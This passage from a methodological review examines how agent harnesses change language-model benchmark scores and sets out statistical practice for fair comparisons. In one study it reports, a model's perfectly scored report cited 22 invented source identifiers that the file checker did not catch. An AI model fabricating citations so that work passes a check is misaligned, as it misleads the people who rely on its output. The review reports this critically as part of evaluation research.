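- **Threshold.** A model below some level of ability can't operate the rich harness and gains nothing, or even loses. Above that level the harness helps, perhaps until models become good enough to do without it.

These hypotheses are about ability. They apply to size only to the extent that larger models are more capable, which is often not true of models from different families.

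### Ten models in a simple and a rich harness

In the broadest test, *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent (simple) and OpenCode (rich) on three coding benchmarks. They ordered the models within each family by a published index of coding ability. Ordering them by parameter count would have given a different ranking and left DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 tied at 671 billion.

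On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the Qwen models fit the compensation hypothesis. OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest, to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Liu and Han found that changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes on their hardest tasks. If the same rate applies here, each advantage has a standard error of √(0.13/300), or about 2.1 points, and the fall of 3.3 points is barely larger than its standard error of 2.9. Hu and colleagues report no reruns, so the main evidence for the trend is that the gap narrowed steadily across the five models.

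They also collected scores from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the fall is steeper. OpenHands's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, partly because a model that already solves more tasks has fewer left to gain. As a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, the lead fell from 29% to 16%. The lead of another harness, listed as Tools, fell from 10.4 to 7.5 points, but by the same measure it barely changed, from 22% to 21%. These scores come from separate submissions, without the controls of the team's own experiment.

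Among the DeepSeek models tested on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode helped those in the middle of the range most. It barely helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the weakest model can't use a complex harness and the strongest doesn't need one.

That reading of DeepSeek-R1 is uncertain. Its runs ended early in OpenCode, averaging 9 steps per task, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek-V3's steps rose from 16 to 36. A model that handled OpenCode's call format badly would produce the same numbers even if it was good at fixing bugs.

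Results on the other two benchmarks point towards amplification. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a whole program from scratch, and in GitTaskBench, it must complete practical jobs using existing repositories. On 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the 54 GitTaskBench tasks, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other. Exactly where it began means little, because each GitTaskBench task is worth almost 2 points.

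The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from the two strongest models, which Hu and colleagues also ran on all 200 ProgramBench tasks:

| Gain from OpenCode (points) | SWE-bench Pro | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.3 |

Bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually touches a few functions, and developers may have trained their models on it heavily. Rebuilding a program requires long exploration of how the original behaves. A strong model seems to need little help with bug repair but to benefit from help with rebuilding. The team cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300, which could favour OpenCode because it fits more tool calls into a step. But the two models averaged only 104 and 142 steps in mini-SWE-agent, so the limit probably ended few runs.

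### A failed prediction on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the compensation hypothesis before collecting any data, predicting that frontier models would be less sensitive to the harness than mid-tier ones. The experiment covered five commercial models, and "mid-tier" refers to the product tier. Each model answered 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each of three harnesses:

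- **ReAct** alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
- **Planner-actor-rater** has the model play three roles. One writes a plan, one carries it out, and one accepts the answer or sends it back.
- **Planner-executor** has the model write a plan without tools and then follow it from a fresh prompt.

The prediction failed on Level 2. Claude Opus 4.7, the top Anthropic model, scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, and 14 points higher when those runs counted as wrong. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses affected all models equally, which is another way of stating the neutrality condition. The Claude models did follow the prediction on Level 1 with the spoiled runs excluded, as the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus.

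Starace reports two flaws in the study. First, ReAct kept the default web browser, while the other two harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor. Second, Anthropic's servers returned an error code that its client library couldn't read, which spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning harnesses. Dropping those runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. For Opus in planner-actor-rater, the lost runs could have put its Level 2 score anywhere between 70% and 86%, so the true gap to ReAct is between 14 and 31 points.

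The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so the difference between them is a cleaner measure of sensitivity. The last column of this table shows that difference for Level 2, excluding spoiled runs. All figures are in points.

| Model | Best minus worst, all runs | Best minus worst, spoiled runs removed | Planner-actor-rater minus planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 | +26 |
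| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 | −4 |

When the tools are the same, changing the harness hardly affects Opus's score and most affects that of Haiku, the weakest of the five models, roughly as Starace had predicted. The 28-point gap for Opus is between harnesses with different tools, and it may come largely from replacing the browser with search.

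Haiku's results also show that more structure can hurt a weak model. On Level 1 it scored 46% with ReAct, 46% with planner-actor-rater and 23% with planner-executor. Answer format may explain the low planner-executor score, though Starace didn't test this. GAIA compares a short string with a reference, and planner-executor only tells the model to return the bare value, while planner-actor-rater provides a submission tool and a rater that checks the format. A model that tends to add a sentence of explanation would therefore lose many more points with planner-executor than with planner-actor-rater.

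### Models below five billion parameters

None of the models in those two studies is very small. Wang and Huang tested models that fit on one consumer graphics card, using five harnesses, including their own, Mingbird. Each of the 18 tasks requires particular files, such as a cleaned dataset or a report, which a program checks. The table gives mean scores from 0 to 1, counting any run that exceeded its time limit as zero.

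| Model | Mingbird | pi | Goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3.5, 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| Granite 4.2, 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| Qwen3.5, 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

The smallest model, run in Mingbird, scored slightly higher than a model six times its size run in OpenCode. This result is fragile, because two repeats of the Mingbird run gave 0.503 and 0.431. The smallest model's lead over the same model in Goose was more stable, at 0.51 in the first collection and 0.48 in the repeat.

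The harnesses differed mainly in how often a run produced any of the required files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none. The share was 6% for Mingbird, 21% for pi, 37% for Goose, 44% for OpenCode and 69% for mini-SWE-agent. Of the 127, 85 exited normally, so an evaluator who treated a normal exit as success would have counted them as successes. The logs for 40 of those 85 contained no error message.

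On one task, the 0.75-billion-parameter model failed completely in pi but scored 0.786 in Mingbird. In pi, the model had to list directories through a Unix shell. The test machine ran Windows, and its working directory had a space in its path. The model wrote the path without quotation marks, so the shell rejected the command. The model sent a directory-listing command 274 times, 273 of them identical, until the context window was full. Mingbird has its own tool for listing directories. The model began to repeat itself there too, but Mingbird blocked the repeated call and cleared most of the context, and the model then finished the task.

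Wang and Huang tested the effect of blocking repeated calls by switching off only that rule. The smallest model's mean score fell by 0.41, and on eight of the 18 tasks it wrote a required file only with the rule on. Wang and Huang had built Mingbird around a different feature, a set of checks that run when the model signals that it has finished. Switching off those checks lowered the two smallest models' scores by 0.08 and 0.12, neither distinguishable from zero, and did not lower the scores of the two larger models.

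Wang and Huang wrote the winning harness, Mingbird, as well as the tasks and the scoring program, so the size of Mingbird's lead needs independent confirmation. More than half of the checks only test whether a file exists or contains certain words. One report with a perfect score cited 28 sources by identifier, but the model had invented 22 of the identifiers. When two reviewers graded 60 outputs without the program's scores, they ranked Goose first and Mingbird second, and otherwise ranked the harnesses in the same order as the program. Mingbird is also the only one of the five harnesses whose prompt tells the model which operating system it is on. The evidence about how small models fail is stronger because it comes from the logs and from switching one rule on and off.

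In *It's Not the Size*, Cho (2026) tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on 21 short text tasks. The models received the tasks as a bare prompt, with tags marking the start of the task and of the output, and in a pipeline that plans, executes, checks and retries. Each task ran once, and one person graded the answers. The table shows how many tasks each model completed fully.

| Model | Bare prompt | Tags | Pipeline |
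|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 17 | 16 |

Llama gained the most, mainly from better formatting. With the bare prompt, seven of its 12 failures were answers in the wrong format, such as prose where the task required JSON. Gemma's gain came partly from extra time. Three of the four additional tasks it passed had hit the time limit with the bare prompt, and the pipeline retried them. The drops of one or two tasks are too small to distinguish from chance, though Cho describes them as harm from a half-built harness.

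### How a floor, a ceiling and a change of family imitate a trend

Cho's table seems to support compensation, because the weakest model gained most and the strongest lost. But Qwen already completed 20 of 21 tasks, so no harness could have added more than one. Wang and Huang show that effects of this kind can produce almost any trend with size. They computed several measures of how much the harness matters from the same runs, using the 15 tasks for which every combination had a usable score:

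| Model | Best minus worst harness | The same without mini-SWE-agent | Mingbird's lead over Goose | Mingbird's lead over its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3.7 billion (Granite) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The first column suggests that the harness matters more as models grow, and the last suggests that it matters less.

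The difference between the best and worst scores grows with model size because the best score rises while the worst, from mini-SWE-agent, stays close to zero. mini-SWE-agent requires a shell command in a fixed format in every reply, and each Qwen model broke this rule so often that at least 15 of its 18 runs ended with a format error. Without mini-SWE-agent, the difference falls from 0.53 for the smallest model to 0.32 for the largest.

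Mingbird scores 0.97 with the largest model, so it can barely improve, while its rivals still have room to catch up. With that model, Mingbird and Goose both have perfect scores on 6 of the 15 tasks. Leaving those tasks out raises Mingbird's lead over Goose from 0.26 to 0.44, much closer to its lead of 0.52 with the smallest model. This correction is somewhat too large because it removes only ties.

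The peak at 3.7 billion parameters comes from a change of model family. Granite is the only model in the series that isn't a Qwen. It never triggered mini-SWE-agent's format error, but it scored zero in OpenCode. Without the Granite row, the values in the second column are 0.53, 0.29 and 0.32, and the peak disappears. The models also ran at different numerical precisions, and a reader could mistake the effect of precision for an effect of size.

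Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't show whether harness effects grow or shrink with model size. The estimated slope of the first measure is +0.20 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.48. They say that settling the question would require tasks that stay hard for the largest model, a set of harnesses that the smallest model can operate, and either a single model family or at least two families at every size.

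### Helping with the interface, and doing the task

No single hypothesis fits all these results. Routine bug repair and the GAIA comparison with equal tools give some support to compensation, while long, open-ended coding gives some support to amplification. The failure of very small models to meet mini-SWE-agent's reply format looks like a threshold, though the harness they couldn't use was the simple one. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a shared harness favours large models, or correct for its effect with a fixed adjustment for model size.

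Some of the unfairness is nevertheless easy to prevent. The worst losses of small models came from obstacles that have little to do with the work: a reply format they couldn't produce, a path the shell rejected, a loop nobody interrupted. Small models also suffer from call formats and prompt wordings that larger models of the same generation often handle without trouble. A fair shared setup for them needs at least the following:

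- Before scoring, a short trial should confirm that each model can make valid calls and write a file in the harness.
- The prompt should name the operating system, the shell and the working directory.
- The harness should return a readable error after a failed call and step in when the model repeats the same call many times.
- The scorer should inspect the files or the database, whatever the exit status.

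Large models should get the same help. Otherwise the comparison becomes unfair in the other direction.

Even general-purpose help can lower some models' scores. Hu and colleagues added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each on ProgramBench with their two strongest models. Compressing the context lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the models lost requirements they needed later. But in Lewis's experiment with a short context window, a set of changes that included shortening tool results helped solve dozens of tasks that had otherwise failed. It is safer to compress only when the window is nearly full, so that a model with room to spare keeps its history.

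At some point, help with the interface turns into help with the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* requires the measured decisions to stay with the model. This rule is easier to apply by asking whether someone who had never seen the benchmark's tasks could have written the feature. A repeat blocker and a note about the operating system both pass this test. The most effective single feature in Hu and colleagues' experiment fails it, because it consists of helper agents that analyse the original program's behaviour, compare the new program with it, and review the submission. These agents raised the two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helpers for general software work, such as design and testing, lowered the scores, so the gain came from knowledge of how to approach ProgramBench, which is part of what the benchmark tests.

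Whether the harness should block repeated calls depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Noticing that an approach has failed is a skill, and a benchmark of how long a model can work unsupervised should measure it. In a benchmark of data cleaning or report writing, it is reasonable for the harness to block repeated calls.

Taking decisions away from a model doesn't reliably raise its score either. In the six-harness experiment, the two harnesses that leave the model the fewest decisions, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, had the lowest average scores, although both ran without some of their usual stages. *The Harness Is the Model* includes a pipeline that runs the bank's identity, account and screening checks before the model sees the case. The pipeline didn't improve compliance with rules about the order of steps, because the models already broke none of those rules when they ran the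 checks themselves with the manual in view.

The same models often got dates wrong. Customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and between 67% and 71% of withdrawal cases ended correctly in each of the five harnesses. Having a second copy of the model review each action didn't help, probably because it made the same mistake. A harness could offer a date calculator, but the model would still have to recognise that it needed one and enter the right dates. If the harness worked out the number of days and put it in the prompt, the benchmark would no longer show which models can apply the rule.

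## Designing the comparison: what to fix, what to tune and how many runs

However much help a harness gives, the evaluator still has to decide what the comparison should estimate. "Which model is better?" can mean at least three things:

- **Fixed-harness score.** This is B(M, H) in one named harness H. A company that has already built its software and wants to know which model to plug into it needs this figure.
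- **Mean over harnesses.** This is the average of B(M, H₁), …, B(M, H_K) over a stated set of K harnesses. It suits someone who recommends a model to many users without knowing which harness each of them runs.
- **Tuned score.** This is B(M, H_T), where H_T is the best setup that a search finds for M within an effort limit T, the same for every model. It estimates what a model can do for a user who takes trouble over the setup.

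### One grid, three winners

The winning model can depend on which of these quantities is compared, as the nine scores from Zhang and colleagues illustrate. The last two columns are calculated from the other three.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 65.5 |

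GPT-5.4 scores highest in the Minimal harness and on the mean, Kimi K2.6 scores highest in the Improved harness, and GLM-5.1 has the best single score. The mean also depends on which harnesses it includes. Without the Minimal harness, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 tie at 61.0. The last column only roughly approximates a tuned score, because there was no tuning. Each model ran in the same three harnesses and did best in the Full harness.

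None of these wins, by margins of 0.5 to 2.5 points, is large enough to rule out rerun noise. If 13% of outcomes change on a rerun, as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, the difference between two averages, each over two runs of 100 tasks, has a standard error of about 2.5 points from rerun noise alone.

### The case for a locked harness

A locked-harness comparison estimates the fixed-harness score. Epoch AI recommends this design for comparing models and names mini-SWE-agent as a suitable harness. It argues that customizing the harness for each model risks hill-climbing, or adjusting the setup until the benchmark score goes up. Epoch recommends using leading products such as Claude Code instead when the goal is to find out what the best current systems can do.

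Ye and colleagues apply the rule strictly, with no model-specific code, prompts or retry rules, as readers can check in the published source. They avoid product harnesses because these change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), similarly describes running every model in Terminus-2 for a fair comparison.

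A common harness suits some models better than others, but the main objection is that it can hide what a model achieves in better software. The programmer Simon Willison makes this point about a SWE-bench leaderboard that gives every model the same system prompt. He considers the shared prompt important for fairness but notes that the results then don't reflect the quality of different harnesses or optimized prompts. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher in a harness based on Claude Code than in the benchmark's own. The gap was especially large after the maintainers corrected some grading errors by hand, and they then declared the benchmark solved.

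The CORE-Bench result is a strong reason not to treat a fixed-harness score as the limit of a model's ability. It is a weaker reason to avoid using a fixed harness, since the score still shows which model works better in that harness. Evaluators who want to draw broader conclusions can run the leading models in a second harness.

Running every model with identical code also leaves some settings to choose, such as the reasoning budget. Ye and colleagues ran each model at its highest reasoning budget. On their general tasks, going from a low to a high budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of passing all three attempts by 23.6 points, but raised GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7. Giving every model a low budget would have looked equally fair, but it would have lowered Gemini's score much more than GPT-5.4's.

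They also set the temperature to 0 for every model, which can be unfair too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, on SWE-bench Verified. In a minimal harness, the model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at its recommended setting (63.5%) and at 0 (63.8%). Fixing a rule, such as "use the developer's recommended temperature", is therefore safer than fixing one temperature for every model.

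### Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses

Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This is the best-known gap between a common harness and a developer's own, but it is less firmly established than it looks because they took both figures from Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents.

The benchmark's official leaderboard, run by Scale AI (Deng and colleagues), also lists the lower figure (45.89 ± 3.60) but has no entry for Claude Code. The software company Quesma (2026) includes the 55.4% in a chart and marks it as self-reported. A gap of 9.5 points on 731 tasks is too large to be sampling error alone, but the two runs may have had different limits, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

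Even the standard setup differs between models on that leaderboard. The five highest entries ran in mini-SWE-agent, while the original results came from SWE-agent. Some models had a 50-turn limit and a cost cap, while others had a 250-turn limit and no cost cap.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of questions about codebases, offers a cleaner comparison because one organization lists both scores for each model. GPT-5.4 scores 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent and 40.8 in its developer's harness, Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scores lower in both cases, with 30.0 in mini-SWE-agent and 33.3 in its own developer's harness, Claude Code.

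The same table also shows how mixing harnesses can distort a comparison of model sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper model, scores 31.2 in Claude Code, which is higher than Opus scores in mini-SWE-agent. When both models run in Claude Code, Opus leads by 2.1 points. These gaps are small, and Scale Labs gives both models the same rank in Claude Code.

### The case for tuning each model

People who deploy a model usually adjust the prompts and tools until it works well, so a tuned score is closer to the performance they will get. This work to bring out a model's full capability is called elicitation, and it can change scores a great deal. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and co-authors in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more.

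For this reason, evaluators often treat a score as a lower bound on ability. Starace reports that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, describes its published results as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation could make a very large difference.

Lower bounds are useful for judging one model but aren't enough to rank models. Suppose model A scores 60% after three weeks of tuning and model B scores 55% after an afternoon. Leaving measurement error aside, A can score at least 60% and B at least 55%, so either could be better. According to Starace, METR's tuning was similarly uneven: its team spent two to three engineer-weeks on harnesses for two models and made a lighter effort for the rest.

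Tuning can also overfit. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, running each once on 100 tasks. If 13% of task outcomes change on a rerun, each score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points around the true value. On average, the best of the ten scores will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations, or nearly 4 points, through luck alone. A model tested with twenty prompts will therefore gain more from luck than one tested with five.

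Both problems shrink if the evaluator tunes on one set of tasks and scores on another:

1. Before any runs, split the tasks at random, keeping tasks from the same repository together so that lessons from one side don't give away answers on the other.
2. State what may change for each model (for example, prompt wording, call format and context handling) and the effort limit.
3. Tune each model on the first set within that limit, then freeze its setup.
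4. Run the frozen setups on the second set and report those scores beside the scores from the untuned default.

Tuning effort can be matched by money or by number of setups, and the choice affects the comparison, as it does for run budgets. The same amount of money allows many more setups to be tried on a cheap small model than on an expensive large one. Trying an equal number of setups on each model removes that advantage, but a skilled engineer who already knows how one model behaves will choose better setups for it. Running the same automatic search for every model would reduce the effect of the engineer's knowledge, though the search program may suit some models better than others.

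Tuning may not be worth the effort for every comparison. In *Harness-Bench*, using some tasks to choose the best harness for each model barely changed mean scores on the other tasks. However, that study only chose between finished harnesses and didn't adapt any to a model.

### The case for a crossed design

A crossed design runs every model in every harness, so it gives all the fixed-harness scores and their mean, and it can separate the effects of model and harness. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. The interaction is then

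I = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₁, H₂)] − [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)].

If the interaction I is zero, the gap between the models is the same in either harness. The models' ranking can reverse only if the interaction is larger than the gap in the first harness.

Zhang and colleagues recommend this two-by-two grid as the minimum and ask evaluators to hold the task order, environment, scoring script, API settings and stopping rules constant. The harnesses should also differ in something that could plausibly affect the results, such as context handling or error messages, because agreement between two nearly identical harnesses would give readers little information.

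Running every model in every harness is more expensive than using a single harness. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their full grid at about $216, while the runs in any one harness cost between $66 and $78. Starace planned 6,255 attempts for five models and three harnesses, three times as many as a single harness would have needed. Researchers must also still use their judgement to choose the harnesses, and a crossed design can't show how a model would do in a harness outside the grid.

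An evaluator can get most of the benefit of a second harness with fewer runs by testing all the models in one harness and only the closest competitors in the other. Starace similarly suggests that even one alternative harness can reveal whether a headline score is fragile. For comparisons of small and large models, the second harness should be one that the small model can operate.

### How much scores move when nothing changes

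Bjarnason and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of rerun noise. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each setup, the highest and lowest scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation of a single run ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

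Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, because parallel computation and rounding on the server can still change which token comes next. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then searched a single file in one run and eventually put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

For two agents with standard deviation σ per run, the number of runs that each needs to detect a true difference δ four times in five is about

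r = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With σ = 1.5, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 2 runs per agent, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36. Many published improvements of 2 or 3 points are based on one run.

### Comparing task by task

These run counts use only each model's overall score. When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can also compare their outcomes task by task. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the first model solves, *c* the number that only the second solves, and *n* the total. The first model's score minus the second's is (b − c)/n, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out.

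If the models are equally good, each of the b + c disagreements is as likely to favour one model as the other. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that b + c coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. The standard error of the gap is about √(f/n), where *f* is the share of the n tasks on which the models disagree.

With 445 tasks and the 13% rate from Liu and Han, this gives

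√(0.13 / 445) = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

A true difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 4.8 points, to be detected four times in five. Liu and Han's exact calculation, with a slightly higher rate of 14%, gives 5.2 points. Treating two scores near 80% as unrelated would raise the standard error to 2.7 points and require about two and a half times as many tasks for the same precision.

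With 45 tasks, the standard error is 5.4 points, and about six outcomes differ between two runs. If all six favour the same side, the probability of that happening by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. If only five differ and all favour the same side, it is 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference of about 13 points would be detected only half the time. At this rate of disagreement, fewer than 55 tasks cannot give an 80% chance of detecting a difference, however large.

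### More tasks or more runs

Comparing two models is harder than comparing two harnesses, because different models disagree on more tasks (26% in Liu and Han's hard set). Suppose that half of this comes from rerun noise and the other half from real differences between the models on particular tasks. With *r* runs per model, the variance of the gap is then about

(0.13 + 0.13/r) / n.

More runs shrink only the second term. The first term reflects which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and only more tasks reduce it. These are the standard errors for 445 tasks, in points:

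| Runs per model | If only these tasks matter | For new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The run counts from Bjarnason and colleagues apply to the first case, where the tasks are fixed. With nine runs, an evaluator can establish that one agent is 2 points better on those 500 tasks, but not that it would lead on another 500. One run on each of 890 tasks gives a standard error of 1.7 points for new tasks, lower than ten runs on each of 445. Running each task twice is still worthwhile, because the evaluator can't measure the noise between runs without a rerun. Beyond two runs, adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs, if more tasks are available.

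*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with 52 runs of each pairing on a single task and a continuous measure of the result. This design can show in detail how one agent's work varies, but a single task isn't enough to rank models on a kind of work.

### Intervals by task

When each model attempts every task several times, the results on any one task resemble each other, so three attempts at each of 100 tasks give a less precise comparison than one attempt at each of 300. A bootstrap by task accounts for this similarity. The evaluator draws a new list of tasks at random from the original, allowing repeats, and keeps all the attempts at each chosen task together. The evaluator then uses that same list for every model and harness to recalculate the gaps between their scores. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated values for each gap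 forms its interval.

Starace used this method with 5,000 draws. One of the statistics, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses, is biased upward because it can't fall below zero and three equally good harnesses will almost always produce some gap by chance. An interval that narrowly excludes zero, as GPT-5.5's did on the harder GAIA questions, is therefore weak evidence of a harness effect. The difference between two harnesses that the evaluator chose in advance doesn't have this bias.

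### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear different by chance. Liu and Han use Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. That difference and all the remaining ones count as unproven.

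The correction covers only the tests the evaluator includes. Liu and Han's 3.4-point gap was still significant after the correction in a single run (p = 0.024), but not when they averaged two runs. An evaluator who ran the test twice and published the more striking result would mislead readers even if they applied the correction properly.

Naming the main comparison in advance helps with both problems. A study of whether a small model can replace a large one may need only one test, so it doesn't lose precision by correcting for the other 44 pairs.

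Two models can be called equal only if the whole interval for the difference between their scores lies within a margin that the evaluator considers unimportant, so a non-significant result isn't enough. The margin should preferably be chosen before the runs. Liu and Han first set theirs at 10 points and tightened it to 5 after running the larger task set.

### Testing for an interaction

To show an interaction, meaning that the gap between two models depends on the harness, the evaluator has to test the difference between the gaps in the two harnesses. A significant gap in one and a non-significant gap in the other aren't enough, because the difference is noisier than either gap. If each model's outcome differs between harnesses on 13% of 445 tasks, its change in score has a standard error of 1.7 points. The interaction is the difference between the two models' changes, so its standard error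 is about 1.7 × √2, or 2.4 points. With that standard error, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of nearly 7 points.

For larger grids, Starace fitted a logistic regression that predicts the log-odds of success from the model, the harness, the difficulty level and a separate term for each question. Adding terms for every pairing of model and harness improved the fit by 82.95, compared with about 8 expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the harness's effect depends on the model, but it is probably overstated because the regression gives each question one difficulty for all models, and so treats a model's three attempts at the same question as more independent than they are.

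The interaction also depends on the scale. A harness that raises one model from 50% to 60% and another from 80% to 90% has no interaction in percentage points, but the second model's gain is twice as large in log-odds. To check whether a harness changes the gap in a published table, the evaluator should test the interaction in points, for instance by recalculating I in every bootstrap draw.

Zhang and colleagues propose partial eta-squared, the interaction's sum of squares divided by the total of the interaction and error sums of squares. For the 18 runs in their own grid, it is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. But the error term includes only differences between reruns, which were unusually small in that study. If the runs had varied as much as the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' data implies for 100 tasks, chance alone would on average produce a larger interaction than the one observed.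 Zhang and colleagues warn that the statistic is biased upward in small grids and advise reporting it with an interval and the number of reversals.

### Success in any attempt and in every attempt

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure consistency. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k (with a caret) is the chance that all *k* do. If a model solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

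```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With five attempts per task, the first model's pass@5 (at least one attempt succeeds) and pass^5 (all five succeed) are both 50%, while the second model's are 97% and 3%.

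Real models fall between these extremes. In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in its training harness solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. For Devstral-2 in the minimal harness, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

The choice of measure can change which product tier ranks first. On the general tasks in Ye and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest average score and the highest pass@3, while the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass^3. Pass@k suits tasks where the user can recognize a correct attempt, for example with a reliable test, while pass^k is better for work an agent must do repeatedly without supervision. Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is never fair.

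### Runs that break

Some runs end without a fair attempt because a server fails, an account runs out of credit or a container doesn't start. The evaluator needs to decide how to handle these runs before seeing the scores. A sensible rule is to repeat runs when something outside the model and harness fails, but to count runs that reach the step, time, context or output limit and grade whatever the agent left behind.

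Liu and Han score runs this way and exclude those spoiled by infrastructure faults. They also grade the final repository regardless of exit status. When they ran DeepSeek's own harness, six runs ended with an error code, but three of those had already produced a correct fix.

A run should be repeated only because of a technical fault, never because of its answer. Starace's program reran attempts that had crashed or never started, but not those that gave wrong answers. The retries were still unequal, because once the Anthropic account ran out of credit, later failures with Claude models were not retried, while failed requests to other developers' models were.

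Dropping runs that still have faults after the retries can bias the score upward, because long, difficult tasks make more API requests and so have more chances to hit an error. Counting every faulty run as a failure biases it downward. It is safer to report both extremes. With *s* successes and *e* faulty runs out of *n*, the score without faults would lie between s/n and (s + e)/n.

In one of Liu and Han's runs, Qwen3.8-27B solved 19 of 43 scored tasks, and two more tasks went unscored because of faults. Its score was 44.2%, but it would have been between 42.2% and 46.7% with those two tasks included. If another model's score falls within that range, the faults alone could determine which model ranks higher, so the evaluator should rerun those tasks before ranking the models.

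## What a report should disclose, and what reports disclose now

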